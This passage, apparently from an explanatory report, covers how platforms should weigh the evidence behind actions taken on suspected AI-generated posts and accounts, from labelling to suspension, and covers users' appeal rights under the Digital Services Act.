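| Send the account to a reviewer | Little, if the reviewer is careful | One high score or unusual match |
| Ask for proof that a person runs it | Some time, and a privacy risk for anonymous users | Repeated unusual behaviour |
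| Label a post as AI-generated | Readers may distrust an honest author | A detector tested on similar short posts |
| Reduce the account's reach | Fewer readers, perhaps without the user knowing | Two independent kinds of evidence |
| Suspend the account | Loss of contacts, posts and sometimes income | Independent evidence about that account, plus human review |
| Name it publicly as part of a campaign | Lasting damage to reputation | Private records that an outside expert has checked |

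An accurate "AI-generated" label can still do harm if readers take it to mean "fake". Users can't appeal reduced reach if they don't know about it. The Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem by requiring platforms to give reasons when they remove a post, restrict its visibility or suspend an account, and to disclose whether they used automated tools. Users have at least six months to complain, and platforms can't leave the decision entirely to software. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body.

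Karr and colleagues recommend that schools look at a student's drafting history before punishing anyone. Users appealing a single-post detector's result can rarely offer that evidence, because hardly anyone keeps drafts of a 30-word post. Their older posts may be the best substitute, especially those written before ChatGPT was released.

To challenge group evidence, a user needs to know what linked her account to the others. A notice that cites only "inauthentic behaviour" gives an innocent person nothing specific to answer. If the platform told her that she had repeatedly posted the same text as other accounts within seconds of them, she could explain that she used a newspaper's share button. The platform could withhold the other users' names and its exact thresholds, which would help the operators of influence campaigns, and show them to an independent reviewer instead.

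A successful appeal should also reopen the cases of everyone the platform suspended on the same evidence. Suppose the platform wrongly suspends the community of 500, and 50 members appeal and win. If it treats each appeal separately, the other 450 remain suspended.
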